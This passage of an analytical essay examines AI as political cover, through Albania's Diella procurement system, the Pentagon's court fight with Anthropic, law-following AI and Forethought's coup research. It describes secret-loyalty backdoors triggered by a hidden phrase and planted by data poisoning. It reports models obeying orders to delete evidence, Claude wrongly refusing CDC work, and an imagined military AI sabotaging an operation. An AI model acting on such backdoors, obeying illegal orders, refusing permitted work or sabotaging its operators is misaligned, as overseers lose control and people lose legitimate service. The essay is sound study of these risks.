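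News reports disagree about how far the case has progressed. An English translation of Anliker's article mentions an "indictment". Koha's summary said in January that the two officials had not yet faced formal charges, while IntelliNews said in August that prosecutors had charged them but had not indicted anyone. The difference is probably mostly one of terminology. Albanian prosecutors can announce accusations, and courts can restrict a suspect's freedom, long before trial. English-speaking journalists may call the first step a charge, an indictment or neither.

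On 3 November 2026 Karçanaj was still under investigation for violating the equality of bidders as part of a criminal group, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The High Court had ended her house arrest after her lawyers appealed, but she must report to the judicial police on the first and third Tuesday of each month and cannot leave the country. In September she and others had asked the High Court to release the property SPAK had seized. There is no sign that prosecutors have sent anyone to trial, and nobody has been found guilty.

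The investigation is still growing. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported that Agasi's arrest in late August raised questions beyond procurement. The former head of the intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, has since been under house arrest, and Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* connects her case to her links with Agasi. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) reported that by 9 November prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against her.

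The allegations suggest that accurate scoring would solve only part of the problem, though they are not evidence that the software is corrupt. If five firms want a contract and someone frightens four of them away, a system that scores bids perfectly will give the contract to the fifth, because it has no other bid to compare. Diella's access to public registers might help with other tricks, for example by showing that two supposed rivals have the same owner. But if the allegations are true, the people who cheated included those who ran the agency that would have operated the system.

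### How an AI system could hide favouritism

Opposition politicians said from the start that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though Semini noted that they did not explain how. One way would be to choose scoring rules to favor a particular firm. For example, two firms might bid to build a computer network, and each might get a score out of 100 for price and another for experience.

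| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Firm B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

Firm A wins if price counts for 60% of the total score, and Firm B wins if price counts for 50%. Either rule would sound reasonable. An official who wants B to win, and can roughly guess the firms' offers, only has to pick the second rule. The system will then apply it without error. Officials can do the same without a computer, but the losers may be slower to object if they think a neutral machine made the choice.

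The operators of a language model can also favour a firm by giving the model instructions that bidders never see. A human clerk given the same order might tell a journalist, and the experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that he would also be more likely than a model to refuse. Loyalty to the prime minister would therefore be a bad quality in a procurement system.

Rama answers that losing bidders will be able to check the process. In his November speech, which Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes, he said that anyone with a complaint would be able to go through the records by hand, page by page. He hoped this would convince people that both winners and losers deserve their results.

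If the government keeps this promise, it will answer much of the objection to secrecy. A losing firm could find a wrong score and use it in an appeal. The firm would find it harder to learn why officials had given price a weight of 50% rather than 60%, unless the records also covered how they wrote the rules. The records would also have to include the instructions given to the model and every change to them.

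Critics also ask who would answer for Diella's mistakes. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way no algorithm can be, and that Albanian law does not define who is legally responsible for what an AI system does. Anliker reports a worry that politicians and officials will blame the AI for corrupt decisions.

The government has a partial reply to this. The decree makes Rama responsible for how Diella functions, so voters at least know which politician to blame. And if people make the final decisions, the official who signs a contract award should be as answerable as before. But an official may approve the system's recommendation without much thought and then say he relied on the best advice available. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people may well excuse him.

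Some critics think Diella's main purpose was to distract people. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. That fits what happened in parliament. Katerina Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. This claim is harder to support, because a chatbot that evaluated no tenders could not have concealed a rigged one, and nobody has shown that the government created it to hide embezzlement.

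Rama also argues that Albanian procurement is better than its reputation. In November he said that 2.4% of procedures the previous year had been negotiated directly, without competition, down from 31% in 2012. He also said that 23% of contracts in 2025 had attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. SIGMA, a European programme that assesses public administration, gave Albania 81 points out of 100 for procurement, the highest score in the region.

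These figures are a reason not to assume that every tender is crooked, but they do not show whether the allegations about AKSHI are true. Prosecutors say that the group manipulated competitions, and the statistics do not distinguish rigged competitions from fair ones. The figures also cover the number of procedures and contracts, not their value, and a few large contracts could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

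### Would a refused businessman believe it?

Rama's remark about a country of cousins describes the same problem that American congressmen had with office-seekers before civil service exams, and Diella could in principle give him the same excuse for refusing friends that the exams gave them. But he has not said that he wants such an excuse. He may have promoted Diella mainly to impress the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030 and which has long pressed it to reduce corruption. He presumably welcomed the world's press attention too.

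Suppose a builder who has supported Rama's party for years loses a €10 million road contract. He asks the prime minister for help, and Rama replies that he can't help because Diella handles tenders. Under the present plan, the builder could easily answer that an official made the decision and Rama could telephone that official. Having an official decide makes it easier to hold someone to account, but it also makes the system less useful as an excuse.

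AKSHI reports to Rama, and the decree puts him in charge of how the virtual minister works. So even if the system decided alone, the builder could reasonably think that Rama could have changed the criteria before the tender opened, or had someone change the system's instructions. The builder would have better reason to believe Rama if a body that the prime minister could not direct or dismiss set the criteria before any firm bid and kept a public record of every later change. That body, or another one outside Rama's control, would also have to run the software.

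The builder would also have to believe that a call to Rama could not achieve more than a formal appeal. That requires an appeals body that can overturn an award, that Rama cannot influence, and that firms can use safely. The alleged kidnapping puts the last condition in doubt. A losing firm that is afraid to appeal has more reason to seek help from someone powerful.

Even then, the builder would probably want to see that other well-connected people had lost. Egypt's government could blame its constitutional court for higher rents partly because the court had also ruled against the government. Diella has no such record, and may begin work in 2027. If a firm close to the government then loses a large contract and the decision stands, that will be better evidence of Diella's impartiality than any of Rama's remarks about cousins.

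Rama might find it easier to convince voters than the builder that Diella is to blame, but he has made this harder by so publicly presenting it as his own creation and "daughter." People who hear that a tender went wrong are likely to connect Diella with him.

Albania already has a body, SPAK, that can refuse Rama's allies more believably than the AI minister can. Its targets have included a former president, the mayor of Tirana and Rama's own deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku. When the New York Times asked about the AKSHI officials, Rama said "we have to wait and see". If a relative of one of them asked him to stop the case, he could say he had no power to, and the relative would have good reason to believe him. That credibility comes from SPAK's investigations into his own government, and there is little reason to think he wanted them.

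## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Edi Rama could praise Diella's independence while his own government kept control of its rules. The Pentagon, by contrast, was using an AI model for which Anthropic, its maker, had set some of the rules. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those rules. When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration banned its products.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. The fullest public account of its dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

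### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

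These two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

Claude also refuses some requests because of how Anthropic trains it and the safeguards around it, regardless of what the contract allows. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

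In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

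### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. An Anthropic executive said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Together the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable, so they make more sense as ways to pressure the company.

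Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump wrote that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

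Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the two laws require challenges in different courts. The two courts disagreed on nearly all the important issues.

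| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth had used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had good grounds to think so |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
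| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation |

The law in the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin reasoned that Congress meant this to cover covert attacks, not a company arguing openly over its terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped this claim and argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

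Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. She concluded that the government acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and violated the company's right to free speech. The government admitted that no law supported Hegseth's order barring contractors from other dealings with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier.

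The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, and that Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". But unpredictability alone does little to justify excluding Anthropic, because its competitors' models are black boxes too.

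In his majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas gave a reason more specific to Anthropic. He noted that the restrictions the company builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

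Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that the company fell inside it, but this is presumably a slip.)

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition of 13 October that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not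 appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide what the military does. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, and Congress writes the laws that both must follow, but nobody elected Amodei. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* makes this case at length and objects that an executive who is not accountable to the public could restrict the military.

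Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander would then depend on the supplier's judgment during an operation, which is worse for him than a fixed rule he can plan around. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since it made the limits less rigid. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and had said publicly that Anthropic never objected to particular operations.

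The argument about elected leaders is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government replied that ending its contract with Anthropic would not keep Claude out of systems that other contractors build. This is a real difficulty, but Michael's risk assessment did not mention it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors.

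The Pentagon also argues that a constrained model might fail when soldiers depend on it. The appeals court took this seriously, and its majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The refusals at the public health agency show that a model can turn down legitimate work, although the agency was using the commercial version, not the national security one.

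But dropping the two contract terms would have done little to reduce this risk. A model refuses a request because of its training and safeguards, and the terms could not make Claude refuse anything. The government more or less accepted this in court when it said it feared Anthropic might alter a future model to reflect the company's moral views, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the fear, a signature on 27 February would not have settled it. The better remedy for unexpected refusals is to test each model on the military's intended tasks, which the Pentagon already did.

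### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. Language models sometimes make mistaken judgments or pursue goals their developers did not intend, and a mistake when choosing targets could kill the wrong people. A manufacturer is well placed to know such weaknesses, and Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and did not second-guess the military's expertise. This argument may not last as models improve, because a company that objects only to unreliable weapons should drop its objection once the models are reliable enough. The two sides could then disagree about who decides when that is.

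The argument about surveillance depends less on how good the models are, and better models could strengthen it. Amodei wrote to Michael that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways existing law did not anticipate. Suppose an agency can lawfully obtain location records for a million people. Its analysts could study perhaps a few hundred of them on their own, but with AI the agency could work out where all million people worship, which protests they attend and whom they visit, even if each step is legal. A promise to obey the law would then protect people much less than it used to.

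Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already illegal and that using autonomous weapons under present conditions would probably break international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" therefore arguably excluded both uses, so it is unclear what the two sides were fighting over.

One answer is that the two sides expected to disagree about what the law allows. Under the Pentagon's wording, its own lawyers would normally settle that question, and few outsiders would learn the answer. A contract that named the two uses would give Anthropic grounds to object even if those lawyers approved. Anthropic gave a different reason on surveillance, where it thought the law itself had gaps. That position is harder to defend on democratic grounds, since filling gaps in the law is normally a job for Congress.

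### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his employees that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and Lin's order does not reproduce the contract's terms.

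Hegseth's January instruction required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's deal should contain it. If the deal contains both the clause and the safety layer, the Pentagon may be willing to accept a supplier's safeguards as long as the supplier can't use them to forbid a lawful operation. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

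The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's two limits for about two years, while its officials gave Claude good reviews. Lin concluded that the public argument provoked the punishment, and that the government might have quietly made a deal afterwards. The appeals court thought the contract term itself was the cause. Michael's email of 4 March fits Lin's view better, although he may only have hoped that Anthropic would give in. A secretary can more easily accept a limit that few people have heard of than one that newspapers describe as a company's victory over him.

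The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the ban. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, that was useful for cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it.

### Why a supplier's refusal makes poor cover

No official in Lin's account welcomed the limits as political cover. Hegseth came closest when he called the concerns "understandable", but he said this while demanding that Anthropic give way. Several former officials, including former service secretaries and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But they no longer had to answer for military decisions, and they may have opposed the designation without wanting the limits.

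An official might have found the limits useful. Suppose a White House aide asks the head of an intelligence agency to have Claude map the contacts of everyone who attended a protest. The agency head dislikes the idea and replies that Anthropic's contract forbids it. The aide can tell him to use another company's model. A supplier's refusal is a weak excuse because the official, or someone above him, can usually replace the supplier. By contrast, British ministers could not switch to a second NICE when they disliked its answer, and Egypt's government needed years to bring its constitutional court under control.

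Hegseth had even less use for such an excuse. He decided what went into the contracts, and the president, the only person who could give him orders, was on his side. Relying on Anthropic's terms would also have meant admitting that a company could stop the American military from doing something. The officials with the most to gain from the limits were probably lower-ranking ones who receive instructions they would rather not carry out, but they had no say in the dispute.

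The case is therefore better evidence about private companies than about AI that answers to public institutions. Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives", which would not apply if Congress banned the same two uses. On its face, his demand for access for "every LAWFUL purpose" would even commit him to respecting such a ban. But a law-following AI would refuse some orders that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved, which would still raise the question of who decides what is lawful. The administration has recently made it easier to dismiss some of the government attorneys who make such judgments, so it might not welcome an AI that also makes them.

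## When a leader gains from being refused

Pete Hegseth objected to limits on what he himself wanted the military to be free to do. The refusals that leaders have tolerated longest mostly affected other people.

| Case | Who pressed the leader | What the body refused | The leader's override | Who knew of it | How it ended or lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil service exams | Party workers who wanted jobs | Clerkships for low scorers | Presidents could take posts out of the system and dismiss clerks | Party workers, who pressed new presidents to use it | Lasts; presidents gave up much of this power, and Trump is taking some back |
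| US base closures | Towns with bases | Keeping the listed bases open | Congress could reject only the whole list; the president controlled how the Pentagon carried it out | Everyone | No new round since 2005 |
| NICE | Patients and drug companies, later the US government | Drugs that cost too much for their benefit | Ministers could pay for drugs separately, and can now change the threshold | Everyone | Lasts, with less independence |
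| Egypt's constitutional court | Tenants and workers who relied on Nasser's controls | Keeping those controls | The president chose the chief justice and could send opponents to other courts | Anyone who followed the courts | Mubarak brought it under control from 2001 |
| Jordan's cabinet | Protesters against austerity | Relief from tax rises | The king appoints and dismisses ministers | Everyone | Lasts; prime ministers change often |
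| England's exam formula | Students and schools | The grades teachers had predicted | Ministers could change the policy | Everyone | Dropped four days after A-level results |
| Australia's Robodebt | People disputing debts | Their own account of their earnings | Ministers could stop the scheme | Everyone | Stopped in 2019 after legal advice and a court ruling |
| Albania's Diella | Relatives and supporters who want contracts | Nothing yet | Officials will decide, and the agency that runs it reports to the prime minister | Any bidder who follows the news | Not yet in use for tenders |
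| Claude at the Pentagon | Nobody; the Pentagon wanted the freedom itself | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon could change suppliers | Everyone | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic; two courts disagree about whether it could |

Nearly every leader in the table had an override that outsiders could have known about, yet some of these bodies gave leaders good political cover for decades, probably because using the override was difficult or politically damaging. A congressman could save his base only by persuading both houses to reject the whole list. King Abdullah can dismiss a prime minister whenever he likes, but he would attract more blame if he governed directly. An Albanian builder, however, would assume that Edi Rama could help him with one phone call.

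None of these overrides stayed secret, but a successful secret override would leave no record. The closest examples are two private approaches that came out later: the White House's wish that the Pentagon encourage a bidder for McClellan's work, and Gavin Williamson's Saturday evening call to Ofqual.

### A hundred requests, and one more

A small model illustrates the leader's bargain. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any published study.

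Suppose people keep asking a leader for things. Granting a request is worth v to him, counting the asker's gratitude and any harm it does him elsewhere. If he refuses in person, he loses r, mostly in support. If a body refuses instead, he loses only s, the blame he still gets. When he has discretion, he picks whichever option is better for him, so he gets the larger of v and −r. With a body that refuses every request, he gets −s each time.

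Let r be 3 and s be 1, and suppose a hundred requests arrive in a year.

| Number of requests | Worth to him (v) | With discretion | With the body | Gain from the body, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −5 | −3 (he refuses) | −1 | 2 | 120 |
| 30 | −2 | −2 (he grants) | −1 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | +4 | +4 (he grants) | −1 | −5 | −50 |
| **100** | | | | | **100** |

The thirty requests in the middle are favours that he grants against his own interest because refusing would hurt him even more. For example, a governor might give a road contract to a bad builder to keep a donor happy. The body frees him from these favours and makes the sixty refusals less damaging to him. He gives up ten things he would have liked, but over the year he is 100 better off.

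If he also makes one request worth 200 to him, such as a plan to stay in office after losing an election, the body refuses that too, and he gets −1 instead of 200. This loss of 201 leaves him 101 worse off for the year than if he had never set up the body.

The body can save him at most r − s on a request, which here is 2, but it can lose him v + s, which has no upper limit. If he wants one thing badly enough, being refused it will therefore outweigh the savings from any number of refused cousins.

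A leader who understands this will let the body refuse favours but exempt what he wants most. If he exempts the request worth 200 to him, his gain returns to 100, and if he also exempts the ten he would like to grant, it rises to 150. Congress did something similar when it gave up clerkships in big cities but kept village postmasterships. Jordan's king shares power over the economy but keeps control of security.

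An override that allies know about removes the benefit, at least if the governor would lose little by using it. When a donor knows that the governor could reverse the board's decision with a phone call, letting the decision stand offends the donor as much as a personal refusal, so the governor loses 3 again. He then gets the larger of v and −r on every request, the same as without a board. If he would lose a great deal by using the override, and the donor can see this, the excuse may still work.

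A hidden override suits the leader best. The asker believes the refusal, so the leader loses only 1 from it, and he can still quietly grant anything he wants. He gains 150 on the first hundred requests and keeps the 200 as well. Exemptions would give him the same result only if he foresaw everything he would want and was willing to state it publicly.

Using a hidden override is risky because whoever benefits may talk. Suppose the leader would lose the 100 he gains from the body in a year if the override were discovered. Overriding a refusal of the request worth 4 brings him 5 more than letting it stand, so it makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. For the request worth 200, he would use the override even if he were certain to be caught. He may therefore let the body refuse him in small matters for years, so a long record of refusals that stood would be weaker evidence of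 its independence than it seems.

The result depends heavily on how likely the big request is. The leader still gains from having the body if that chance is at most 100/201, or just under one half. A leader who can't imagine wanting to stay in office illegally may sincerely agree to be bound. Anwar Sadat set up Egypt's constitutional court, and twenty years later it obstructed Hosni Mubarak.

The result also depends on how much blame the body absorbs. In the Zurich experiment, when a die made the choice, the dictator still received about two thirds of the punishment he would have received for choosing himself. If s is 2 instead of 1, the leader gains 60 on the worst requests, nothing on the middle ones, and loses 60 on the ten requests he wanted. These cancel out, so the body is worth nothing to him even without the big request.

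The model leaves out other reasons a leader might accept limits, such as wanting to reassure investors or believing that rulers should obey the law. It also assumes that every refusal is final and that everyone who makes a request is equally well informed.

### What a law-following AI would refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such agents would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper warns against an "AI henchman", which obeys its user, and follows the law only when getting caught breaking it would hurt that user. Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language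 models can read statutes and court rulings directly.

They illustrate the danger with a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save their eyesight, and a warden who wants to make an example of them forges a doctor's note to stop it. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the federal civil rights statute applies only to persons. The medical staff would not be liable, because the agent deceived them. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

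Prosecution would not deter the agent either. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of a president who orders the assassination of a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but an AI henchman would have no punishment to fear. The article suggests that Congress should fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The requirement would cover agents used in surveillance, prosecution and prisons, but perhaps not those that write leaflets for national parks.

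A leader would get less cover from a law-following AI than from an exam board, because most of the favours in the table were legal. A congressman in 1880 broke no law by finding a clerkship for a party worker, and a law-following AI would have helped him do it. Suppose, as a rough guess, that only twenty of the sixty worst requests are illegal, and two of the ten that the leader likes. The AI's refusals then spare him 40 and lose him 10, so he gains 30 instead of 100. The AI would still refuse the request worth 200 if it was illegal, so he would now accept the bargain only if he put the chance of such a request below about 15%.

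The AI would be more useful where the favours are crimes. Rigging a tender for a cousin is illegal in Albania, so an AI that refused to help with it would turn down many of the people Rama says are hard to refuse.

Some models have refused illegal orders in tests, but others have obeyed. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers had a fictional chief executive give AI agents criminal instructions, including orders to delete incriminating messages, and ran the scenario ten times for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused every time, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, and Grok-4 refused in half the runs. Newer models have superseded several of these, so the variation between models matters more than the individual scores.

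*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) also found wide differences between models in a task close to Diella's. It tested twelve models as procurement chatbots under identical conditions, and the most compliant followed the regulation 46 percentage points more often than the least compliant. Including the rule in a model's instructions was not enough to make it comply. The paper concludes that choosing a model is itself a governance decision. A prime minister who wanted a lenient system could therefore choose a less compliant model without ever ordering it to break a rule.

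### Which laws, and whose reading of them

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey some laws but not all. They care far more about murder and the Constitution than about jaywalking, and they leave the exact list to later work. In August 2025 they discussed the idea with more than forty scholars in Cambridge. The resulting report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely, so an agent that applied every rule to the letter could be harsher than anyone intended.

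Refusing too much is a more immediate problem. The proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and endangers the soldiers who depend on it. A weapon with looser standards would kill civilians. In the model, the leader loses 5 each time the system wrongly refuses a request worth 4, which is as much as he gains from two or three refused favours. A cautious system could quickly lose its political value, and he would have a respectable reason to get rid of it.

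*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes this objection seriously. It says it is hard to draw the line on what a government model should refuse, and favours a small set of constraints with broad public support. It also concedes that some safeguards would slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that only slightly reduce the government's capabilities. This approach seems sensible, partly because a short list gives a leader fewer excuses to abandon it.

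Somebody must also decide what the law means. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to Justice Department lawyers. If the government's AI agents accept all such interpretations, a president who wants something illegal needs only a memo that calls it legal. The memo would override the agents' refusal, and could do so secretly if it were classified. But if the agents ignore the president's lawyers, an elected official loses authority to judges, or to whoever trained the model. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments that Congress could impose the requirement anyway, but they worry about how the current Supreme Court would view it.

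One answer is to have the AI agent predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. They acknowledge that many rules binding the executive never reach a court, which leaves the agent little to base a prediction on. They also worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

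In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson suggested a variation in which the AI predicts how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, the machines would follow judges who joined a coup. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that obedience to the law can go too far, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson thought this was a fair point, and added that a country that automates its army will settle in advance, intentionally or not, whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis.

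### Secret loyalties

AI could make the hidden override much easier to build. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, clerks and workers, any of whom may refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people. A leader could then have systems that openly obey him alone, or systems with a "secret loyalty", which appear to serve the state but work for him.

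They argue that heads of state will push for obedient systems even if they aren't considering a coup, because obedience helps them with everyday goals, which are the ten requests worth 4 in the model. A president may want an AI without legal checks so that he can get an ordinary policy through faster, but the same AI would also help him stay in office.

The simplest hidden override would be a secret phrase that switches off an agent's legal constraints, a possibility O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise. Such triggers, called backdoors, are already feasible. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes. An AI with a backdoor could honestly refuse a prime minister's cousins for ten years, and its records would show nothing wrong until he typed the phrase.

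Forethought's remedies aim to make sure that no one person can arrange this. Its main proposals are:

- AI systems should follow the law and should refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in another system.
- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and the military should buy from several independent developers.
- Outside auditors should be able to examine a model, its training data and the code that produced it.
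- Government agencies should log their use of AI as official records, and software should report suspicious behaviour to a body such as a congressional committee.

The coup report also gives leaders a selfish reason to agree. Nobody knows who will first have the chance to seize power with AI, so everyone, including the powerful, gains from making such a seizure impossible. This holds in the model up to a point. Suppose a rival is as likely as the leader to get the chance, and the leader would lose 200 if the rival took it. A rule that binds them both removes the leader's possible gain and an equally likely loss of about the same size, and he keeps the 100 he gains from refused favours. The Latin American parties that Geddes studied were in much the same position when they held equal shares of patronage.

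The argument weakens once a leader is in office and has access to the systems, because his chance is then much better than his rival's. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. It hopes that most potential coup leaders are opportunists who would not go looking for a chance. It also hopes that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot change on its own. Anthropic kept its terms despite the Pentagon's demands, but they no longer protected anyone once the Pentagon had excluded the company.

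Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill describe a similar danger in Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*. In one imagined future, a military AI concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the AI's maker of building an ideological weapon and switches to a competitor's obedient model. In the other version, both parties helped write the rules for when the AI will assist the military, and experts tested them in public. The AI helps with the operation and stays in use.

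The approach called "compromise alignment" means finding rules, before a crisis begins, that a broad coalition of powerful people can accept. It would probably leave the AI with fewer grounds for refusal than many ethicists would like. Its advantage is that it fixes the rules while most leaders still think they are unlikely ever to want to break them.

### An AI compared with a commission

An AI has some advantages over a commission as political cover. Unlike a commission's members, it has no relatives who could profit from its decisions and no hope of a better job after the next election. It can also refuse any number of people and give each of them reasons the same day. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that another system can search.

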